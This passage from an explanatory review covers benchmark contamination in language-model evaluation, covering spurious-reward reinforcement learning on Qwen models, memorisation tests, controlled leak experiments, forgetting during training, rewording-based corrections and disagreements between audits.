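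where rᵢ is its reward. If two of four solutions are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct solutions get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes the tokens in solutions with positive weights more likely and those in the others less likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning, replacing the correct answers with progressively worse reward signals. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

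| Solutions that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those with a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Any with an answer in a box | 13.8 |

On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewards for correct answers. On AIME 2025, which took place after the models' training cutoffs, the weaker signals all changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage. Random and wrong-answer rewards rarely helped Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models and made some of them worse.

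### Completing a question from its first words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 might have memorised MATH-500, so almost any training could help it retrieve the answers. Or it might be better at mathematics than Llama, so even noisy training was useful.

To test for memorisation, the researchers gave the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each question and had it continue. They counted how often it reproduced the missing text exactly, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer to the original question.

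One MATH-500 question is "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" The answer is seven, because n can be any divisor of 24 except 1. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then answered seven. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors and answered 16.

The table shows the results when models were given the first 60% of each question. AMC is a set of 83 questions from the American contests that lead to AIME. For LiveMathBench, Wu and colleagues used 100 contest questions from the May 2025 version, which came out after Qwen2.5.

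| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: completed / answered | Qwen2.5-7B: completed / answered | Llama 3.1 8B: completed / answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% / 53.6% | 21.2% / 30.8% | 3.8% / 2.4% |
| AMC | 42.2% / 43.4% | 33.7% / 24.1% | 0% / 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% / 13.3% | 13.3% / 6.7% | 0% / 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% / 2.0% | 0% / 3.0% | 0% / 1.0% |

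Being good at mathematics doesn't help a model guess the exact wording of a question, so the completion rates are strong evidence of a leak. The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams are the fairest comparison because they have the same format. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 of the 30 from 2024 but five of the 30 from 2025. Llama completed four from 2024 and three from 2025, so the endings of the 2024 questions weren't much easier to guess.

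The answer rates on incomplete questions have to be judged against how well each model solves the full ones. This version of Llama 3.1 8B solved only 1.6% of MATH-500 even with the full questions, so its 2.4% on incomplete ones means little. The Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, is a better comparison. It correctly answered 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the incomplete ones, or about a third as many. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 72.2% and 53.6%, or about three-quarters as many. On LiveMathBench, Qwen solved only 7% of the full questions, so its low answer rate on the incomplete ones is weak evidence that it hadn't seen them, and its completion rate of zero is stronger evidence.

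OpenAI's enlarged MATH training set can't be the source of the leak, because it leaves out MATH-500. Wu and colleagues suspect public code repositories that store benchmark problems with their solutions. The earlier Qwen-1.8B model had also completed passages from MATH test questions, and the Zero-CoT Probe later detected signs of memorised MATH-500 answers in Qwen2.5-Math.

The newer Qwen3 models gave similar results. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions, but none from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The chat version, Qwen3-8B, completed only 5.8% of MATH-500. This test can evidently miss memorised text after a model is trained for chat, so a low completion rate doesn't show that a chat model is uncontaminated.

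High completion rates also don't measure how much contamination inflated a model's score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on MATH-Perturb suggest that it could solve many of the questions whose wording it may have memorised.

### Training on arithmetic that no model had seen

To find out whether random rewards work without a leak, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems. Their dataset, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in expressions of one to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

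45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

and its answer is about 8586.000365.

Models almost never get every decimal place right, so an all-or-nothing reward would rarely be 1. In the runs with correct rewards, a model that answered a when the true answer was b received

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For the problem above, an answer of 8,586 would earn almost 1. An answer of 8,500 would earn 0.495, because it loses the full 0.5 for being more than 1 away and another 0.005 for being 1% off.

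The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it never beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

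Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains Qwen's gains from random rewards on MATH-500. Their experiment with new, long calculations is evidence that ability alone doesn't explain the gains. It is weaker evidence for contamination, because the calculations differ from contest problems in other ways besides being new. A habit that helps with contest problems may not help with dividing fractions to several decimal places.

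### A low starting score

Part of the gain from random rewards came from the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues gave it the bare questions, but only 50.6% with Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text and markers placed around a user's message. The model had not been trained on conversations in that format. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official prompt and started from 49.4%. Training with random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, slightly below the 72.2% the model could already reach without the template.

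*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that replacing the official prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without any training. Much of what looked like learning from random rewards may therefore have been recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

This doesn't rule out memorisation, because the template suppressed that too. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% correctly with the template and 53.6% without it. If the model recovered from the template's effect, it could regain both its problem-solving ability and its recall of memorised answers.

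### Did random rewards strengthen a habit of writing code?

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so something else must push the model in a useful direction. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that restricts how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% either way, a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Random increases and decreases would otherwise cancel out, but without an effective upper limit, tokens that were already likely can become more likely.

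Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism and argue that the likely tokens are memorised answers. Shao and colleagues argue that they belong to useful habits from pretraining, and their main example is reasoning in code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it had no means of running the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of those questions right, compared with 28.0% when it used only ordinary language. (One table in the paper gives 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.)

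With random rewards, the share of solutions containing code rose to as much as 95.6%. When the researchers made every solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python," Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15 points and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell by 21.6. Such a large effect from one sentence makes it likely that writing code contributed to the gains from training.

Increased use of Python wasn't the only cause of the gains, however. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any solution that contained Python, the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared. But the gain from rewarding wrong answers was as large as before on MATH-500 and somewhat smaller on AMC and AIME. They suggest that training also reinforced other habits, such as avoiding repetition.

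The code habit and memorisation are hard to separate. Some of Qwen's correct answers to incomplete questions included Python, which suggests to Wu and colleagues that it had trained on benchmark problems with detailed solutions. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, but stopped using code when they put a question into a different story. These results suggest that the model has a real method that familiar wording triggers, but it could have learned that method from leaked solutions.

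### Later attempts to separate the two accounts

Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As the model trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text. On LiveMathBench both measures stayed high, and in Llama and OLMo both rose.

The team traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20 of the network. They then built a detector for signs of memorisation in layer 19 and weakened 50 neurons there whenever it fired. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model answered correctly only after training with spurious rewards, but on none of the 30 AIME 2025 questions or 100 LiveMathBench questions.

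Weakening the neurons turned 19 of the 128 correct answers into wrong ones. This is good evidence that memorisation contributed to some of the gains, but the other 109 answers stayed correct. Yan and colleagues think the memorised information is partly spread across other layers, so their test may miss some of it. They also treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, including any that the model got right only because it had adapted to the prompt.

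*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that contamination isn't the whole explanation. It reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math. It also argues that clipping alone provides no useful learning signal, and proposes instead that random rewards harm stronger models less because these models write fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded by chance. But its tests were also mainly on MATH-500, and QwQ comes from the Qwen team, so QwQ is a poor control for a leak in Qwen's training data.

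Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the benchmark by testing OLMo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took one saved version of the model from the end of general pretraining and another from early in the next stage, which used more carefully chosen data. They trained both versions on identical solutions with identical random rewards, 16 times for each of two sets of solutions.

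| Source of the solutions | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The random tokens contained no question to remember, so the training must have drawn out something more general, such as the habit of working through a problem and giving the answer in the right form.

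Random rewards can therefore work without leaked questions, though the average gains were much smaller than the best runs suggest. The results also concern a different model and easier problems, so they don't show how much of Qwen's 21.4-point gain on MATH-500 came from memory. Contamination, the code habit and the unsuitable prompt probably all contributed, but none of these experiments measures how much each one added.

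In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains to clipping and habits such as writing code, and don't mention contamination. But they now warn that large gains on Qwen models may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Which claims were weakened, and what changed

The controversy cast most doubt on methods reported to improve reasoning with little or no supervision. One method, test-time reinforcement learning, rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Another trains a model on a single example with a correct answer. Shao and colleagues retested both on ten models and found that they worked consistently on Qwen, but often not on Llama or OLMo. Training on one example raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points, only 4.6 more than random rewards did. The same doubt applies to methods that reward a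 model for being confident, where their results come from testing Qwen2.5 on MATH-500.

Training with correct rewards gave the clearest gains on AIME 2025 and the only steady gains on RandomCalculation.

Both teams recommended testing on several families of models, and Wu and colleagues also called for uncontaminated benchmarks. Some later papers have done at least part of this. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which presents a training method that needs no correct answers, still uses MATH-500 and Qwen models. But it also tests a Llama model, and it tests Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2026 and from HMMT 2025 and 2026, all newer than the model.

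*Seirênes* (2026) reports that its method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME 2026 from 5.3% to 17.8%. The paper treats AIME 2025 as a clean test for Qwen2.5 but not for the newer Qwen3 models, and acknowledges that AIME 2024 may overlap with its training questions. The gain on AIME 2026 can't come from answers Qwen2.5 memorised in pretraining, since Alibaba released the model in September 2024, but it could still come partly from the model adapting to the test's format.

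A control run with random rewards can help detect such effects, and a summary of the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends one. *Olmo 3* (2025) used random rewards as a contamination check and found no gains. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of the contaminated model, also gained very little from random rewards.

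## How much does seeing a test raise the score, and can the inflation be removed?

Auditors of a finished model can only infer how much contamination raised its score, but researchers who train their own models can measure the effect by training two that differ only in whether they see the test.

### Up to 3,162 copies of MATH

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test split. Each model was trained on a total of 20 tokens per parameter, so every added copy replaced some web text.

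Models trained on up to about 10 copies of the MATH test got almost none of its questions right, just like models that hadn't seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum.

The test split is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training text and 21% of the smallest model's. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the reported size for Llama 3, 100 copies would be about 0.001%. The jump at 100 copies is therefore weak evidence of how many copies a large model would need for a similar effect.

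The researchers then paraphrased the questions or changed their numbers. Scores fell to 0.04% or less, even for models trained on 316 copies. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised text and learned no mathematics from it. The renumbered questions are weak evidence for this, because the clean models also scored about 0% and were probably too small to solve competition problems whatever their training data. The paraphrased questions are better evidence, because the memorised answers were still correct and the models failed to retrieve them.

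The team also found that an error in a widely used testing program caused it to mark only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct. The developers fixed the error in August 2025, but some MATH scores produced with earlier versions of the program are too low, possibly by more than the inflation that auditors look for.

### Temperature and the length of the solution

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters when a model picks its next token. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token. At a higher temperature τ, it picks at random, with the probabilities

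pᵢ(τ) = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ),

where pᵢ is the model's original probability for token i. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. At temperature 1, those probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 the likelier token gets 98.8%, and at 1.5 it gets only 81%.

To recite a memorised solution perfectly, a model has to pick every token correctly. If each correct token has a probability of 99%, the model will recite a 100-token solution perfectly 37% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2%. At temperature 0, it would recite both perfectly every time.

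Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores hardly changed up to a sampling temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same change reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of about 400 tokens.

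Length matters less when a model becomes surer of itself as it recites. The team approximated the loss at the t-th token of a solution as

loss(t) = e + a · t^(−b).

If e is above zero, the model has a constant risk of going wrong at every token, so its chance of finishing falls exponentially with length. If e is close to zero and b is above 1, the risks shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite, and the model can recite even very long solutions. Sampling at temperature τ roughly divides b by τ. A model with b = 1.2 therefore has an exponent above 1 at temperature 1, but at temperature 1.5 the exponent falls to 0.8 and the model again fails on long solutions.

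Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that auditors could develop tests for contamination by varying the sampling temperature. Such tests may work less well on strong models, because a model that can solve a problem doesn't have to reproduce any particular text and may recover from an unlucky token. High temperatures also lower the scores of clean models, so a drop in score alone would not show contamination.

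### Can one copy be worth more than unlimited clean training?

Even a single copy lowered the models' loss on the MATH test split. To put a value on this, the researchers fitted a curve to the losses of models of different sizes:

L(C) = E + k · C^(−α).

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, and E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. For clean models, E was 3.594. Almost all the contaminated models had a lower loss than that, including those that had seen one copy of the test. By this measure, training on one copy of the test lowered the loss more than any amount of clean training could.

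The claim assumes that the curve holds indefinitely. The models cover only a hundredfold range of computation, and the limit applies to one type of web text. A loss of 3.594 is a perplexity of about 36, which is very high for text this formulaic. In the Skywork audit, Llama 2 13B had a loss of 1.36 on GSM8K's test split. The benchmarks and tokenisations differ, but it seems likely that a larger clean model trained on more mathematics could get well below the supposed limit.

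The claim is also about loss, not correct answers. Models trained on one copy of the test still scored close to zero on MATH, so a leak can make the text much easier to predict without raising the score.

### Forgetting during long training

Developers now train most models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on up to 16 times that amount, adding only new text. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH for models that had seen few copies of the test but raised it for those that had seen many, because the copies became a smaller share of the training text. The effect reversed at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

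Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, had found the same with seven benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice and none devoted to mathematics. They inserted some questions into the training text from 4 to 144 times and held out 10,000 others. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, scored 52% on the held-out questions, 68% on those inserted four times and 95% on those inserted 144 times.

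Four copies raised scores much more here than ten copies of MATH did in the other study. One likely reason is that these tests compare the probabilities of a few given answers, so a small shift in those probabilities can change the result. To solve a MATH question from memory, a model may have to write hundreds of tokens correctly.

Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model and continued training it on new text. After a further 100 tokens per parameter, the advantage had disappeared even for questions seen 144 times. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, some of the advantage remained. In a separate analysis, the model retained questions best when their copies were spread evenly over training, which is probably closer to how popular questions occur on the web.

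A test on OLMo-7B, a larger open model, gave similar results. Training it on four copies each of four benchmarks raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, although scores on two of the benchmarks were still about 2 points too high.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. The share of an early update that survives directly in the final parameters is

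w = (1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) … (1 − γₙλ),

where γ is the learning rate at each later step and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of the update, but after 100,000 steps only 5% is left. In the experiments, models forgot questions even faster than this. Using the formula, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, though they could not test this directly.

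*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a replication that also found substantial forgetting. After the same amount of further training, the model still scored significantly higher on the questions inserted 144 times, though differences between the groups of questions may have contributed.

### Can later training bring the effect back?

A leak that no longer raises the score after pretraining may matter again once developers fine-tune the model. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they put five copies of the GSM8K test split into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models scored higher at first, but by the end they scored about the same as the clean ones.

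The researchers then trained all the models on GSM8K's official training split, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning. The contaminated models again scored higher, by 2 to 4 points in nearly every case. After training on worked solutions, they had almost no advantage on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions. After reinforcement learning, they also had an advantage on GSM-Plus, though a smaller one, so part of that gain may have been real improvement.

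The gaps are small for a test with 1,319 questions. A difference of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance, as in the comparison of GSM8K with GSM1k. The consistent direction of the gaps across models is better evidence than any single gap, but Kocyigit and Yildirim did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

Schaeffer and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on the MATH training split. This lowered the loss on the test split for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of it and raised the loss for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models' loss on questions with changed numbers mostly fell, which suggests that fine-tuning overwrote memorised solutions. The two studies don't conflict, since five copies is within the range where fine-tuning lowered the test loss.

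### LeakScale: measuring the effect on the same questions

Outside such experiments, leaked questions may simply be easier than the others. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoids this problem by comparing each question with itself. (This is a different Singh from the one who led the search of Llama 1's training text.)

LeakScale has 2,048 small programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task leaves one value open and offers four options. For example, a Python task might ask for all records above a threshold, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the possible thresholds. A private list links each task's code name to the correct option, and the task itself contains no clue to it. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, so it should score 25%.

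Singh split the tasks into two matched halves and trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to an existing model. Adapter A learned the answers for one half and adapter B for the other. Every task therefore has a score from an adapter that saw its answer and one from an adapter that did not. Over F tasks, the estimated effect is

effect = (1/F) Σ (accuracy with the answer seen − accuracy with it unseen).

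Both adapters had the same amount and kind of training, so neither task difficulty nor fine-tuning in general can explain the difference.

The table gives the effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. For the last column, Singh renamed the tables and columns in the SQL tasks and the input fields in the Python tasks.

| Model and language | Accuracy: unseen / seen | Effect | Effect on paraphrased tasks | Effect on renamed tasks |
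|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% / 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8–3.7) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% / 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7–8.7) | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% / 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9–11.5) | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% / 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0–5.6) | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The design shows convincingly that exposure caused the gains. The size of the gains can't be applied to mathematics benchmarks, where a model can often work out an answer it doesn't remember. The size also depends on the training recipe. Each answer occurred 64 times in the training data, but Singh ran the adapters at a scale of 0.28 to 0.44, presumably well below full strength. The intervals cover only variation between tasks, because each row has only one pair of adapters.

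LeakScale's paraphrased and renamed tasks keep the original code name, so a model can still use that name to recall the answer. The results are therefore no evidence that models can still recall memorised answers to ordinary word problems after the problems are reworded.

### Do memorised answers survive rewording?

Schaeffer and colleagues' models lost their whole advantage from seeing the test when the wording changed. But Yang and colleagues raised Llama 2 7B's score on the original GSM8K questions from 14.6% to 86.7% by training it only on paraphrases of them, and the 13B version gained almost as much. In Lan and colleagues' tests, the Zero-CoT Probe also detected a leak when the training data contained only paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues saw gains from soft contamination in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

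Schaeffer and colleagues trained on the originals and tested on paraphrases, while Yang and colleagues did the reverse. Schaeffer's models were much smaller, were trained from scratch and couldn't solve the problems without contamination. Yang's team fine-tuned models that already understood language well and could solve some of the questions. The experiments also used different benchmarks, and MATH is harder than GSM8K.

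In one experiment, rewording the test questions removed about half of the advantage a model had gained from training on them. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Decontamination*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the original wording of half of the GSM8K test questions. The model scored 40.1% on that half, 28.8% on the same questions after GPT-4 had reworded them, and 18.6% on the unseen half.

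The most plausible explanation is that a capable model recognises two wordings as the same problem, while the small models had learned little more than strings of tokens. But the existing experiments can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of when the questions appeared in training.

An experiment could settle whether model size or training stage determines if the advantage from seeing a test carries over from one wording to another. It would use several sizes of model from one family, all with otherwise clean pretraining data. At each size, some copies would see the questions during pretraining and others during fine-tuning, equally often. Within each group, some would see the original wording and others paraphrases. The researchers would then test every model on the originals, new paraphrases and renumbered questions, choosing problems easy enough for even the smallest clean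 model to solve a few. If the advantage carried over between wordings only in large models, whatever the stage, size would be the cause. If it carried over in small models too, but only after fine-tuning, the training stage would be the cause. A first step that takes less compute would be to fine-tune Schaeffer and colleagues' published models on paraphrases of MATH and test them on the originals.

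### Rewording questions at test time

If rewording removes some of the benefit of a leak, it might also help correct a contaminated score. Zhu and colleagues' method and a newer one in *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) both do this without changing the model or searching its training data.

A detector first finds questions that the model has probably seen. It averages the probabilities of a question's least likely tokens, and flags the question if that average is fairly high. GPT-4 then gives each flagged question a new setting, such as sweets instead of eggs, but keeps the numbers, the calculation and the answer. The detector checks the new version, and GPT-4 can reword it up to three times.

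Zhu and colleagues report that this reduced inflated accuracy by 22.9% on GSM8K and 19.0% on MMLU. They didn't test it on MATH. The percentages are relative drops in the score, not the share of the inflation removed. The score on the unseen half of each benchmark gives a rough idea of what the score should have been.

| Benchmark | Seen questions, original | Flagged questions reworded | All questions reworded | Unseen questions |
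|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.1% | 30.9% | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| MMLU | 87.5% | 70.9% | 61.3% | 53.6% |

On GSM8K, the method removed 9.2 of the 21.5 points of inflation, or 43%. It didn't remove more partly because its detector flagged only 62.7% of the leaked questions. But even rewording every leaked question removed only 53% of the inflation.

The reworded questions don't seem to be harder, since the original Llama 2 7B, which had not been fine-tuned on the test, scored 12.6% on the old wording and 13.3% on the new. Fine-tuning on half the test also raised the score on the unseen half from 12.6% to 18.6%, so some of what the model learned helped it on other questions. A correction that brought the score back to 12.6% would remove that improvement too.

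The result is harder to judge for models with unknown training data. Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score fell from 79.8% to 75.6% with the detector and to 73.0% when GPT-4 reworded every question. Mistral-7B's fell from 41.7% to 41.4% and 39.7%, respectively. Without a clean version of each model, nobody can tell which figure is closest to the score that model would have had if nothing had leaked.

### Why a matching average isn't enough

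Other correction methods change how the model generates its answers. Researchers usually test them on a deliberately contaminated model and compare its corrected score with a clean version's score. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that this comparison can make a poor correction look perfect.

Suppose a clean model solves each of two questions half the time. After correction, the contaminated model always solves the first and never solves the second. Both models average 50%, but the correction has not restored the clean model's success rate on either question.

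To detect such errors, Hou and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and estimated how often each model solved it. If cᵢ is the corrected model's rate on question i and kᵢ the clean model's, the two possible comparisons for N questions are

gap between averages = |Σ(cᵢ − kᵢ)| / N

average gap per question = Σ|cᵢ − kᵢ| / N.

In the first, a rate that is too high can cancel one that is too low. In the second, it can't.

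A correction that made the model fail every question would score quite well on the second measure, because the clean Llama 2 7B had a low success rate on most GSM8K questions. Hou and colleagues therefore grouped the questions by how often the clean model solved them and gave each group equal weight.

They tested four methods on a copy of Llama 2 7B trained on 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions:

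- TED samples many answers and discards those that are too similar to the model's temperature-0 answer.
- LNE-blocking estimates from the model's uncertainty how contaminated each question is, and intervenes more strongly where the estimate is high.
- Shortcut neuron patching suppresses neurons that seem to carry memorised answers.
- RailCap, their own method, watches for answers that drift back to the temperature-0 answer. Whenever the last four tokens match a passage in it, RailCap lowers the probability of the passage's next token to that of the runner-up, if it was higher.

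The table gives the results in percentage points. "Inflation left" is the part of the average gap per question that comes from rates that are too high, and "Ability removed" is the part that comes from rates that are too low.

| Method | Gap between averages | Inflation left | Ability removed | Gap with equal weight for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 32.4 | 35.2 | 2.8 | 32.6 |
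| TED | 28.6 | 32.0 | 3.4 | 32.5 |
| Shortcut neuron patching | 17.8 | 20.9 | 3.1 | 24.8 |
| LNE-blocking | 2.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 29.3 |
| RailCap | 7.9 | 12.1 | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| Failing every question | 21.9 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 49.0 |

LNE-blocking leaves almost no gap between averages, but only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. The average gap per question is still 18.8 points, about half of the 37.9 points without correction. If each group is weighted equally instead, the method is hardly better than no correction.

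Errors that cancel out don't affect a leaderboard average, but they may not cancel for another model or another kind of leak. When Hou and colleagues contaminated models with paraphrased questions instead, the equally weighted gap was larger with LNE-blocking than with no correction in all three models they tried.

RailCap had the smallest equally weighted gap in all six combinations of model and leak, but the gap was still between 14 and 23 points. Some of that is sampling noise, since two sets of 50 answers from the same clean model differed by an average of 4.1 points per question. RailCap also needs token probabilities, which most closed models don't provide. Published models usually have no clean version, so auditors can't check whether a correction by any method worked.

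## How far can an audit's verdict be trusted?

Outsiders can rarely check a verdict on a published model directly, because most developers keep their training data private. But several audits have examined the same models, so outsiders can partly check a verdict by seeing whether the audits agree.

| Model | Benchmark | Audit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | Xu and colleagues: training split against test split | no sign (difference of 1.0) |
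| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | GSM1k: newly written questions | drop of 2.7 points, could be chance |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | ConStat: new questions, adjusted for difficulty | inflated by 8.3 points |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | GSM8K | GSM1k | drop of 7.2 points |
| Phi-2 | GSM8K | Xu and colleagues | no sign (−2.0 on perplexity) |
| Phi-2 | GSM8K | GSM1k | drop of 6.3 points |
| Phi-2 | GSM8K | ConStat: new questions | no significant inflation |
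| InternLM2-7B | GSM8K | Xu and colleagues | strong signs of training on the training split |
| InternLM2-7B | GSM8K | ConStat: new questions | no significant inflation |
| Qwen3 | GSM8K test split | Zero-CoT Probe | no sign (confidence 0.50 to 0.59) |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, mostly training questions | CoDeC | 28.2%, against 1.3% for a clean model |
| Qwen3 | MATH-500 | Zero-CoT Probe | memorised answers, mainly from token probabilities |
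| GPT-4o | GSM8K | GSM1k | drop of 0.2 points |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K test split | Zero-CoT Probe | contaminated (confidence 0.855) |

### Why audits disagree about the same model

Xu and colleagues looked for familiarity with the wording of GSM8K. The small difference between the two splits could mean that Mistral-7B had seen both, but its accuracy fell by only 6.2% and 5.3% on the paraphrases, so it had probably not memorised the wording of either. ConStat compares only scores, so it can detect inflation from training on reworded test questions, or from a developer keeping whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K. Neither would necessarily affect Xu and colleagues' measure.

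The gap between ConStat and GSM1k is harder to explain, because both compare scores on old and new questions. Mistral-7B scored about 39% on GSM8K in both audits, so the difference must come from the new questions or from ConStat's adjustment for difficulty. Part of the difference may be chance, since the 95% interval for the drop on GSM1k runs from about −1 to 6.5 points and ConStat's lower bound is 4.5 points. A true inflation of 5 or 6 points would fit both results, but it would fit less well with the 1.1-point drop Mistral-7B showed with GSM1k's alternative prompt.

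A verdict on one model is also weak evidence about related models. Other researchers made Math-Shepherd by training Mistral-7B further, so its larger drop may come from their data. Dekoninck and colleagues ran ConStat on six chat models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, with 1.8 to 110 billion parameters. With new questions as the reference set, only the 4-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score was significantly inflated, by an estimated 5.4 points.

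The two results for Qwen3 barely conflict. The Zero-CoT Probe used the official GSM8K test split, while more than 80% of the questions in the CoDeC audit by Senatorov and colleagues came from the official training split. The probe tests for memorised answers, while CoDeC is also sensitive to familiar style and wording. The two audits may also have tested models of different sizes, since Lan and colleagues list theirs only as "Qwen-3". Qwen3-4B's CoDeC score on GSM8K, 28.2%, is well above the clean model's, but CoDeC's developers now treat scores below 40% as no evidence of contamination. On MATH, where Qwen3-4B's CoDeC score was higher (45.9%), the probe also found signs of memorised answers.

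GPT-4o's results differ because it could reason step by step on GSM1k but had to answer at once in the probe. Answering at once can reveal memorised answers that hardly affect the model's ordinary score. The InternLM2 results are also compatible with each other, since practice on the training split helps with new questions too.

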